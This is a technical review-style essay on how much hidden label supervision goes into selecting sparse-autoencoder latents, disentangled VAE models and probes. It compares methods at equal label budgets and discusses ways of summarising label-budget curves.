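AxBench's search for the best steering strength used additional labels. It tried 14 strengths on five instructions, which gives 70 answers per concept, each rated for whether the concept was present. The plain SAE baseline chose its latent without labels but used these ratings to choose its strength. Choosing among 14 strengths takes less than 4 bits of information from the labels, and every steering method in AxBench was tuned this way. Prompting and fine-tuning had no strength to tune.

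These ratings can do little to repair a poor latent. If its written direction doesn't lead to baseball, changing its strength won't help. But a good direction at the wrong strength scores close to zero, so a comparison can be badly misleading if one method gets more tuning than another.

### Selecting by effect on the output

Since AUROC selects on the wrong side of the latent for steering, Arad and colleagues select on the other side. To compute the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and boost the latent strongly. They then take the best-ranked of the latent's twenty tokens and compute

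P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is its rank among all tokens, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the P of the boosted model minus that of the unaltered one. A token that rises from almost nothing to the top of the ranking with probability 0.8 gives the latent a score of about 0.8. The calculation takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor.

The score needs no concept labels, because it compares a latent's effect with the latent's own token list. Arad and colleagues also choose the steering strength without labels, using the number of listed tokens that appear in the output relative to a measure of how unnatural the text has become. With the score, one can find latents that steer towards something, but a person or another model still has to identify what that is and match it to a request such as "baseball". In their test on AxBench, the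 published descriptions provide this match, so naming the latents still involves supervision.

Arad and colleagues tested the filter on the larger Gemma-2 model, leaving out latents below a minimum output score:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
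| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the result as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. At layer 31, however, three-quarters of the gain over AxBench's figure was present before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge caused this. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculated the score differently. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings, while Arad and colleagues first average each rating over the answers. Suppose one fluent answer mentions baseball but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but never mentions baseball. Both score 0 under AxBench's rule. Averaging first gives 1 for the concept, 1 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, which have a harmonic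 mean of 1.2. The comparison with ReFT-r1, whose figure comes from AxBench, is therefore unreliable.

Comparing the filtered and unfiltered rows is safer, since both are scored the same way. The filter clearly helps at layer 20, and in a separate experiment, removing the same number of latents at random brought no significant gain. But the filtered SAE can't serve a user who asks for a concept whose latent was discarded. It is scored only on the concepts that remain, while ReFT-r1 is scored on all of them.

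### Fifty pairs from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen combine the two kinds of selection by filtering latents by output score and matching them to Stack Exchange tags. On several forums, the latents they selected steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference, but less well than prompting.

Their match score is a variant of F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the posts a latent marks have the tag) and recall (how many of the tagged posts it marks). With TP for correct marks, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is

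F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), where k = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts that have the tag, and π₀ is a reference share that the experimenters set. The factor k makes rare and common tags comparable by adjusting F1 to the value the latent would have if every tag had the share π₀. Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001, so false alarms lower the score sharply. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball", which makes k about 10. A latent that detects 60 of them with 20 false alarms has an ordinary F1 of 0.67 and a calibrated F1 of 0.33. A second latent that detects only 30, with no false alarms, scores 0.46 on both. The calibrated score therefore reverses the ranking and selects the second latent.

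Each pair of a tag and a latent gets the best of 19 thresholds on the share of tokens where the latent is active. Tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001 are excluded. A forum with 100 usable tags has about 13 million pairs, so keeping only the best fifty is highly selective.

Jørgensen and Hansen tune the strength separately for each of the fifty pairs. The judge rates answers to 20 instructions at 20 strengths, 400 answers in all. Each round of cross-validation uses 15 instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench too, although Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all latents and present their own tuning as a departure from it. The two papers differ in the amount of tuning, with 400 judged answers against AxBench's 70,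 and in how they apply the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the latent, adding enough of its written direction to bring its value to α. Clamping is unlikely to explain the improvement, because in AxBench it did worse than plain addition (0.088 against 0.165).

They tuned settings such as π₀ without using layer 17 or the forums on chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics, so the results on that layer and those forums show that the settings transfer. These results don't show that the method works for a new concept without labels, because the pipeline still uses the cooking forum's tags to find latents for cooking.

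### Is this the same contest?

AxBench uses a fixed set of 500 concepts and requires a vector for each, even those the SAE represents poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen use the data to choose which concepts to include. Both results can be true of the same SAE. If its steering score were 0.60 on 50 concepts and 0.12 on the other 450, its average would be 0.168, close to what AxBench found. A procedure that selected only those 50 would score 0.60, near the LoRA reference.

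The tags are also easier targets. Prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's descriptions, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the simpler labels. They argue that easier targets can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting on the concept rating was wide for randomly chosen latents with their published descriptions but nearly closed for the selected pairs. This is good evidence that the tags describe what the selected latents do, but weaker evidence that SAEs rival LoRA, because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts. A fair comparison would train LoRA and ReFT-r1 on posts with the same fifty tags and tune them equally. It would also report how many of the tags a user might request have a usable latent.

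One of their ablations is more informative about the SAE itself. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so latents chosen almost entirely for activating on a concept also turned out to produce it in the model's output. This is surprising given SAE-A's results. One plausible explanation is that SAE-A must return a latent for every concept, even when no good one exists, while the top-fifty rule keeps only the closest matches. Another is that the tags come from thousands of posts by many writers, so a latent for one writer's style is unlikely to be selected. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

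The result may not extend to other models, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach. Their examples show that the judge can be too strict. When steering towards "cavalry" changed a chicken in the answer to a horse, the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept.

### Replacing the dictionary with a random one

A good score after selection could come from the selector, which searches tens of thousands of candidates, or from the dictionary, which supplies them. One way to separate the two is to keep the selector and deliberately make the dictionary worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by restricting the training of three SAEs, each with 73,728 latents, on Gemma-2-2B. The frozen-decoder SAE keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values, and the frozen-encoder SAE does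 the same with its encoder directions. The soft-frozen-decoder SAE can adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

For detection, they choose the latent with the largest difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, and fit a probe to that one latent. For causal editing, they replace latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The table gives results for one common type of SAE, BatchTopK:

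| | Detection, layer 12 | Detection, layer 19 | Editing, layer 12 | Editing, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.720 | 0.512 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.554 | 0.493 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.509 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.641 | 0.492 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures come from different baselines. Detection depends on the directions a latent reads, which the frozen-decoder baseline still learns. The frozen encoder is a better control for detection than either baseline cited, because its reading directions stay random. At layer 12 it scores 0.138 above chance (0.5), compared with 0.221 for the trained SAE. So using labels to choose among random reading directions is enough to get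 about three-fifths of the dictionary's apparent success at detection. At layer 19 the share is nearly three-quarters.

Unlike the success of the coin-toss latents, this kind of luck carries over to fresh examples. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction of a given concept, but the best of 73,728 random directions has about 0.09. If the concept makes a large difference to the activations, even this slight alignment lets the latent detect it, including in new text. Korznikov and colleagues therefore warn that the size of a dictionary alone can inflate detection scores. Comparison with a random dictionary of the same size protects against this, but a held-out test set does not.

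The editing result for the soft-frozen decoder is weaker evidence than it looks, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature, thirty times what chance would give. The fully frozen decoder is a stricter control, and at layer 12 it edits much worse than the trained SAE. At layer 19 every score is close to 0.5. An edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving other facts alone, so the results there can't distinguish the dictionaries. Editing also selects latents with a trained mask, which makes a yes-or-no choice for every latent and can encode far more label information than the choice of a single latent.

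Training the dictionary does help. Across thirty comparisons with frozen variants in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better at single-latent detection in 21 and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, applied a similar control to the suppression of private data. They fine-tuned three models on invented clinical notes containing names, patient numbers, telephone numbers and email addresses. For each model, layer and type of data, they selected the latent whose suppression most reduced the probability of the true data on one set of examples. On another set, they compared it with random directions of the same size at every token.

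In 17 of 36 cases, the selected latent lowered the probability enough to count as a success by the usual standard. Only one case passed when Lee and colleagues also required the true tokens to fall in the model's ranking and both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction. For names at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, they drew 20 other latents at random from the same SAE and applied a push of the same size with each. All 20 suppressed the names more than the selected latent did. In the case that passed, none of 20 random latents came close to matching the selected one. Selecting by raw effect can evidently pick out a latent because its push is large, even if its direction is no more effective than those of other latents.

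This control gives more reason to doubt the suppression results than Jørgensen and Hansen's steering result. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from producing a telephone number, but few will make it write coherently about baseball. Repeating the Stack Exchange selection with a frozen dictionary would show how much of the steering depends on the directions the SAE learned.

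## Disentangled representations: an unsupervised method that needed labels to be chosen

Using labels to choose an SAE latent has a precedent in image research. In the late 2010s, researchers trained networks without labels to find the factors that vary across a set of pictures, but needed labels to tell which networks had succeeded. Unusually, they measured how much selecting networks with labels mattered and how many labels it took.

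### One coordinate per factor

Suppose a program draws pictures of an apple and chooses its size and colour independently. Size and colour are the factors of variation. A network then encodes each picture as a short list of numbers, called coordinates. Its representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate, so that turning a green apple red changes one coordinate and leaves the others nearly unchanged. An entangled representation may hold the same information, but every coordinate changes with both size and colour.

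The best-known method for learning such representations comes from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*. It modifies the variational autoencoder (VAE), which has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE. The VAE's encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over codes z, with a mean and a spread for each coordinate. Training maximises

E_q[log p(x|z)] − β · D_KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

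The first term is high if the decoder can rebuild the image from z. The second penalizes information in z by measuring how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed distribution p(z), in which the coordinates are independent and each is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the penalty. This amount is 0 if the coordinate ignores the image (μ = 0, σ = 1), and about 3.8 if it has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues expected a larger β to push the network towards an efficient code with separate coordinates for independent factors.

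The objective contains no labels, but someone has to choose β. Higgins and colleagues used 250 for photographs of celebrities, 20 for 3D faces and 5 for chairs. Data likelihood is a poor guide, because a higher β can improve disentanglement while worsening reconstruction. In their abstract, they describe the discovery of factors as "completely unsupervised", then explain that one can tune β with weakly labelled data or by visual inspection.

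### Why the images alone cannot decide

A simple example shows why a learner might need such help. Let z₁ stand for the apple's size and z₂ for its colour, both independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

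Rotation preserves distances, so the new pair has the same density and its coordinates are also independent. An apple at z = (1, 1) has ẑ = (1.41, 0). If only its size grows, to z = (2, 1), then ẑ becomes (2.12, −0.71), so both new coordinates change. A decoder that rotates ẑ back and then draws the apple produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that starts from z, so the images give no reason to prefer size and colour over the two mixtures.

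Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. Let z have d > 1 coordinates and a density that factorises, p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f, from the range of z onto itself, such that

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

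The second condition means that every original factor affects every new coordinate. The proof reduces other distributions to the Gaussian case by stretching each coordinate until it is normally distributed, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. The result therefore also holds for distributions without rotational symmetry, such as the uniform. If a method recovers z perfectly, the images are equally consistent with the factors f(z), and the method's representation is completely entangled relative to those factors.

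The theorem covers arbitrary generative models. Locatello and colleagues note that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because real data can have structure that a method can exploit with suitable assumptions. Those assumptions have to be true of the data and narrow down the solutions the method can reach, but they need not come from labels. Experiments were needed to test whether the assumptions built into existing methods were good enough.

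### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the VAE, each with a different penalty, on seven sets of simple images whose factors they knew. They trained each variant on each set with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models with the same network architecture.

They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which require the true factors. One is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each factor, it takes the information that the best coordinate carries about the factor, subtracts the information that the second-best carries, and divides by the factor's entropy. If size has an entropy of 2 bits, and the best two coordinates carry 1.6 and 0.2 bits about it, the gap is 0.7. After the 45-degree rotation, the two coordinates would carry equal amounts, and the gap would be 0.

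On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a lucky run with a bad setting beat an unlucky run with a good one. Researchers who introduced new objectives had thus been competing over a smaller source of variation than penalty strength and seed combined.

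Good runs were hard to recognise without labels, because reconstruction error, the training objective and other label-free quantities had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen in one case worked in others. On the same data set and measure with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure changed too. They add that finding one good model among many proves only that such a model exists, since a user without labels would not know which one to choose. Finding a good latent in a large SAE has the same limitation.

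Other researchers have disputed how far this pessimism should go. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) proposes a label-free selection method that favours models whose latents keep their meaning from one seed to another. It also criticises the labelled measures, because a model may represent colour by hue, saturation and brightness, and a measure based on red, green and blue would penalise it even though neither system is more correct. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still called selection without supervision an open problem, and offered another label-free method. Agreement between runs is a sensible criterion because it shows that the data and the method together favour one set of coordinates, but these need not be the coordinates a person has in mind.

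A high score was also of doubtful value. Locatello and colleagues did not find that more disentangled models reliably needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. The journal version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a model can count as disentangled by one measure but not by another.

### A hundred labelled images

If choosing a model requires labels, researchers need to know how many. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four of the data sets to find out. They argue that picking good runs by looking at the pictures is also supervision, and that it should be made explicit in papers.

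In their main experiment, they trained each group of 36 models without labels, used a small labelled set to choose which model to keep, and tested the result on 10,000 other images. With 100 labelled images, MIG and one other measure ranked the models much as most of the full-sized tests did. A hundred images is 0.01% of the largest data set and 0.5% of the smallest, but each image is labelled with a value for every factor, so the total is several hundred labels.

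The labels could also be crude. Sorting each factor's values into at most five bins did no apparent harm, and replacing 10% of the values with random ones had little effect. Labels for only two of the factors still gave a useful ranking, though a weaker one. Labeling 1,000 images instead of 100 did not improve the selected models. This makes sense because choosing among 36 candidates can use only about five bits of information from the labels, and 100 images evidently provided enough.

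The alternative is to train on the labels. Locatello and colleagues added a term to the VAE objective that trains the first coordinates to match the labelled factors, one coordinate per factor. They kept a tenth of the labelled images to choose among the trained models. With 100 labelled images, this approach beat selection alone in 70.5% of comparisons across data sets and measures. That share fell to 67.5% with noisy labels, 64.8% with binned labels, and 50.0%, or no advantage, when the labels covered only two factors. Unlike selection, training kept improving with more labels on some data sets and measures.

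They also trained an encoder on the labelled images alone. On SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, it did worse than the methods that had the same labels but also used unlabelled images. The unsupervised training had therefore contributed something, so these methods were more than ordinary supervised learning here, even though labels were used to choose them.

### Validation sets and prompts

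Researchers in other fields have found the same kind of hidden supervision in their benchmarks. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) point out that researchers in many papers trained models on 1,000 labelled images of house numbers but tuned the settings on about 7,000 other labelled images. In practice, someone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

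With a realistic validation set, the tuning might not have been possible. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 examples, and the methods often differed by about a point or less. When Oliver and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of the size of the training set, they could no longer tell the methods apart. Equal tuning also shrank the apparent benefit of unlabelled data. An earlier paper had reported that one method reduced the error on a standard image task from 34.85% to 12.36%. When the supervised baseline got the same 1,000 rounds of tuning as the method using unlabelled data, the reduction was from 20.26% to 16.37%.

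Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) found a similar problem with prompts in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. In few-shot learning, a language model answers a new question after seeing a handful of solved examples in its prompt. Researchers had often chosen the prompt's wording by its accuracy on many more labelled examples. Perez and colleagues instead used only the five examples given to the model to choose among about 12 prompts for each of 41 kinds of factual question. The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, and recovered only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt had about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt.

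Five labels were too few to choose among a dozen prompts, but 100 labelled images were enough to choose among 36 image models. The number needed for safe selection depends on how much the candidates differ and how noisy the score is. Perez and colleagues propose a comparison that applies in every case, between a tuned method and supervised learning that gets both the training and the tuning labels.

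### Do unlabelled images carry supervision?

In *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, Dong Lao (2026) extends the complaint to the images themselves. Photographers usually put a tiger in the middle of the frame, and web searches for cups often return cups with the handle on the right. A model trained on such pictures absorbs these human choices. Training objectives also contain human choices. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two altered versions of one image similar representations, which assumes that the alterations leave the subject intact. Mirroring, for example, is harmless for a picture of a cat but can reverse the meaning of a road sign.

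Lao also examined the 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, from 2020 to 2025. A growing share used a model that others had already trained. One of the most common was CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. A method that uses CLIP to discover tigers "without labels" therefore relies on captions in which people wrote "tiger". Lao asks authors to disclose such dependencies in a short checklist covering pretrained models, how the data were collected, the alterations a method treats as harmless, and any tuning on evaluation data.

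Lao considers the objection that all learning depends on human choices, so the distinction between supervised and unsupervised learning is only verbal. Lao replies that if assumptions are unavoidable, there is more reason to state them. That is a reason to disclose assumptions, but not to count every one as a label. From a centred tiger, a learner can infer that pictures tend to have a main subject, but not which pictures contain tigers. If such regularities counted towards the label budget, no method's budget could be stated. The captions used to train CLIP are different because they contain information about the concept being tested. Lao also concedes that some useful assumptions, such as those based on geometry or motion, do not reduce to human bias.

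Another objection is that performance matters more than categories, which is reasonable for someone who only wants a working classifier. Lao answers that strong results may not carry over to new kinds of data if nobody knows which assumptions produced them.

### What carries over to sparse dictionaries

An SAE assumes that its decoder is linear and that few latents are active at once, and the theorem does not account for either assumption. These assumptions rule out the rotation. A 45-degree turn changes the code (5, 0) to (3.54, −3.54), which uses two latents instead of one and raises the L1 penalty from 5 to 7.07. In general, the function f in the theorem can be any smooth distortion, which a linear decoder could not undo. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) lists several results in which sparsity or a similar constraint makes the factors recoverable, including experiments where a sparsity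 penalty on the decoder helped break the rotational symmetry of VAEs.

However, sparsity does not always leave a single solution. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that for some dictionaries, any sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In a toy dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, the activation (5, 3) is 5 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, or 1 times the first plus 5 times the third. Both codes are exact and use two latents. A penalty on the sum of the latents' sizes would favour the second code (6 against 8), but the currently popular TopK SAE only limits how many latents are active, so its loss is the same for both.

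The ambiguity arises because the first and third directions are so similar. Nelson and colleagues show that the codes become nearly unique if a dictionary D roughly preserves length,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for a small δ, on the combinations of latents that occur in the data. This requires latents that are active together to have nearly perpendicular directions. For the first and third directions of the toy dictionary, δ is 0.8.

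The theorem's broader lesson does carry over. An assumption selects a solution, but that solution is right only if the assumption is true of the data. If a model represents some concept densely, spread over many directions, a sparse dictionary will split it up however well the training goes. The dependence on random seeds has also reappeared. Nelson and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained twice on the same data learned different dictionaries or codes. Their definition of identifiability requires only that independent runs agree. They regard this agreement as a precondition for finding a model's true concepts, but nobody can check whether a method has found those concepts without already knowing what they are.

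## 113 probing tasks and a harmful-intent classifier: comparing methods at equal label budgets

Researchers needed labels to pick out the useful parts of what SAEs and disentangled image models had learned without supervision. Probes need labels too, so a fair comparison gives every method the same labels and repeats the test at several label budgets. AxBench plotted performance against label budget only for ReFT-r1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) plotted it for probes on raw activations and probes on SAE latents across more than a hundred tasks. They hoped SAEs would help when labels were scarce, but found no such advantage on average.

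### The tasks and the probes

Each of the 113 tasks is a yes-or-no question about a text. Some, such as whether an athlete plays baseball or a place is in Manhattan, are easy for anyone who recognises the name. Others, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page, are hard even for people. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, took the activation of the last token at layer 20, and trained probes to predict the answer from it. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

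The baselines were five standard learners trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on a few principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each was tuned over ten settings. An SAE probe used the same training examples.

1. Run the SAE's encoder on each training activation, which gives a value zⱼᵢ for latent i on text j.
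2. For each latent, compute the absolute difference between its mean value on the positive texts and its mean value on the negative ones:

dᵢ = | mean of zⱼᵢ over positives − mean of zⱼᵢ over negatives |

3. Keep the k latents with the largest dᵢ.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those k values, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

In the toy example, the third latent had the values 5 and 2 on the baseball posts and 1 and 0 on the others, so its d is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. This method uses the labels twice, to select the latents and to weight them. Because d is in raw units, a latent with large values can outrank one that separates the two groups more cleanly.

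Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 and k = 128 with SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, which makes six SAE probes.

### Choosing a method by its validation score

With so many probes, the best test score on any task is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this with a rule they call the "quiver of arrows", where the arrows are the methods in a practitioner's toolkit. They pick the method with the highest validation AUROC, since a practitioner wouldn't have test scores, and record its test AUROC. They do this once for the baselines alone and once for the baselines plus the SAE probes. The difference between the two test scores measures what SAEs add to the toolkit.

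This difference can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has a validation score of 0.91 and an SAE probe has 0.93, while their test scores are 0.90 and 0.88. Adding the SAE probe to the quiver then lowers the test score by 0.02, because the probe is selected for its higher validation score. An extra method helps only if its validation scores are a good guide to when to use it.

The n labels cover both training and validation. With more than 128 labels, each method holds out a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, it uses six-fold cross-validation, and with 4 to 12, it leaves out two examples at a time. Two or three labels are too few to hold any out, so the rule uses the training score instead.

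### No average gain, even with few labels

In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, the rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the quiver slightly lowered the average test score. This was expected, because an SAE's code loses some of the information in the activation and a plain probe has plenty of data in these conditions.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made learning harder in three ways. They tested scarcity with 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. They tested imbalance by varying the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, and noise by flipping between none and half of the training labels in 11 steps. Because noise also corrupts the validation labels, they dropped the quiver in that condition and compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe (k = 128, on the smallest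 SAE). SAE probes brought no average improvement at any setting, although the rule chose them on up to 40 tasks in each condition. The Llama experiments gave the same result.

These results count against the prediction that a dictionary fixed in advance helps most when labels are few. But the arithmetic supports that prediction only for choosing a single latent, and the study tested a looser version. Choosing 128 latents out of 16,384 can take nearly 1,100 bits of information from the labels, compared with 14 for one, and the regression then also fits 128 weights. With ten labels, such a probe can easily fit noise.

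Kantamneni and colleagues chose k = 16 and k = 128 after experiments with 1,024 examples, where larger k did better. Those values may not suit ten examples. At the smallest budgets, most methods had perfect validation scores, and the rule broke ties in favour of SAE probes, taking the smallest SAE and then the largest k. The 128-latent probe was therefore often the SAE method selected at the budgets where a single latent had the best chance of doing well. Adding a k = 1 probe to the quiver would test the prediction more directly.

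A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, also questioned the use of layer 20, because the model may not represent every concept with a few latents there. If it doesn't, a plain probe can still combine many weak clues, while the performance of a probe limited to k latents drops more. The respondent agreed in principle but expected little difference in practice.

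### When the baseline improves

Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until they built a stronger baseline. The clearest case involves probes that read more than the last token. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents this way, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, or from 1 to 9 of the 46 datasets for which they list scores.

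The baseline, however, still saw only the last token. They gave it a way to read the whole text too:

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ·q)

The vector q determines how much each token counts, and v is used to detect the concept in it. When both methods could choose between the last token and the whole text, SAE probes won on 4 of the 46 datasets (8.7%). More than half of their apparent advantage had come from giving them more text than the other method.

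One result does favour weaker supervision. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so many of those labels are doubtful. Scored against that vote, a single latent that responds to ungrammatical text was more accurate on the disputed sentences than a 128-latent probe, which beat logistic regression. All three were about equally accurate across the whole dataset, so the latent must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. A classifier less able to fit the labels also copies fewer of their mistakes. Logistic regression could still help find such mistakes, since the sentences where it contradicted the labels most confidently were also mostly mislabelled.

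Newer SAEs have not clearly changed the result. Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) describe their own gains on these tasks as marginal and report clearer gains on another benchmark, though they also write that improved SAEs, including their own, have since answered the objections.

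### Turning a curve into a number

Label-budget curves are harder to compare across methods than single scores, and researchers summarise them in several ways. Suppose two methods have the following invented test AUROCs.

| Labels | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Method B | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A comparison at 1,024 labels would call this a tie. At 16 labels, A leads by 0.14. The most direct summary is the area under the curve when the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the budget. Álvarez Casado, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA*, a paper on sensing heartbeat and breathing without contact, give a version that rescales the axis to run from 0 to 1. For budgets n₁ to n_B with scores S₁ to S_B,

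λ_b = (log n_b − log n₁) / (log n_B − log n₁)

A = Σ (λ_{b+1} − λ_b) · (S_b + S_{b+1}) / 2

Each budget in the table is four times the previous one, so each step in λ is ¼. Method A's area is (0.825 + 0.86 + 0.91 + 0.94)/4 = 0.884, where 0.825 is the average of its first and last scores. Method B's is 0.826. This area is an average score over budgets, not the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). On a linear axis, the interval from 256 to 1,024 labels would dominate the average, and the difference between the methods would shrink from 0.058 to 0.009.

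The choice of axis thus determines how much results with few labels count, and a single number can also hide a change in which method is ahead as labels increase. Álvarez Casado and colleagues compared a network pretrained on unlabelled signals with an identical one trained only on labels. In one configuration, pretraining led by 3.74 points of area, but the purely supervised network was ahead at both 50% and 100% of the labels, so it was the better choice for someone with all the labels.

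Another summary treats labels as a message to compress. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S. The first block has no probe to help it, so each of its labels costs log₂K bits, where K is the number of classes. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on every label sent so far, and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. The online description length is the total:

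L = t₁ log₂K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(y from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | h from tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. The later labels add little to the total if the probe can learn from few examples, but much more if it has to memorise each new case.

Continuing the invented example, suppose the blocks end at the five budgets in the table. Encoding the first four labels takes 4 bits with either method. Suppose A then uses 0.80, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.30 bits per label in the following blocks, and B uses 0.95, 0.75, 0.42 and 0.30. Those blocks contain 12, 48, 192 and 768 labels, so the total is about 335 bits for A and 362 for B, compared with 1,024 for sending the labels without a probe. The early difference between the methods shows up in the totals but is small, because every label has the same weight and most of them come late. Description length is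 in effect the area under a curve of prediction loss, instead of AUROC, with the number of labels on a linear axis.

Neither summary shows whether a method could have learned an arbitrary rule just as quickly. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity addresses this by subtracting the method's score on a control task with random labels from its score on the real task, and we can compute it at every budget. The control would need adapting for tasks like the 113 probing tasks, because no method can predict a random label on a text that never recurs, so every method would score 0.5. The random labels would have to depend on something that recurs, such as the text's last word, so that memorising them could help on new texts.

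### What the budget has to count

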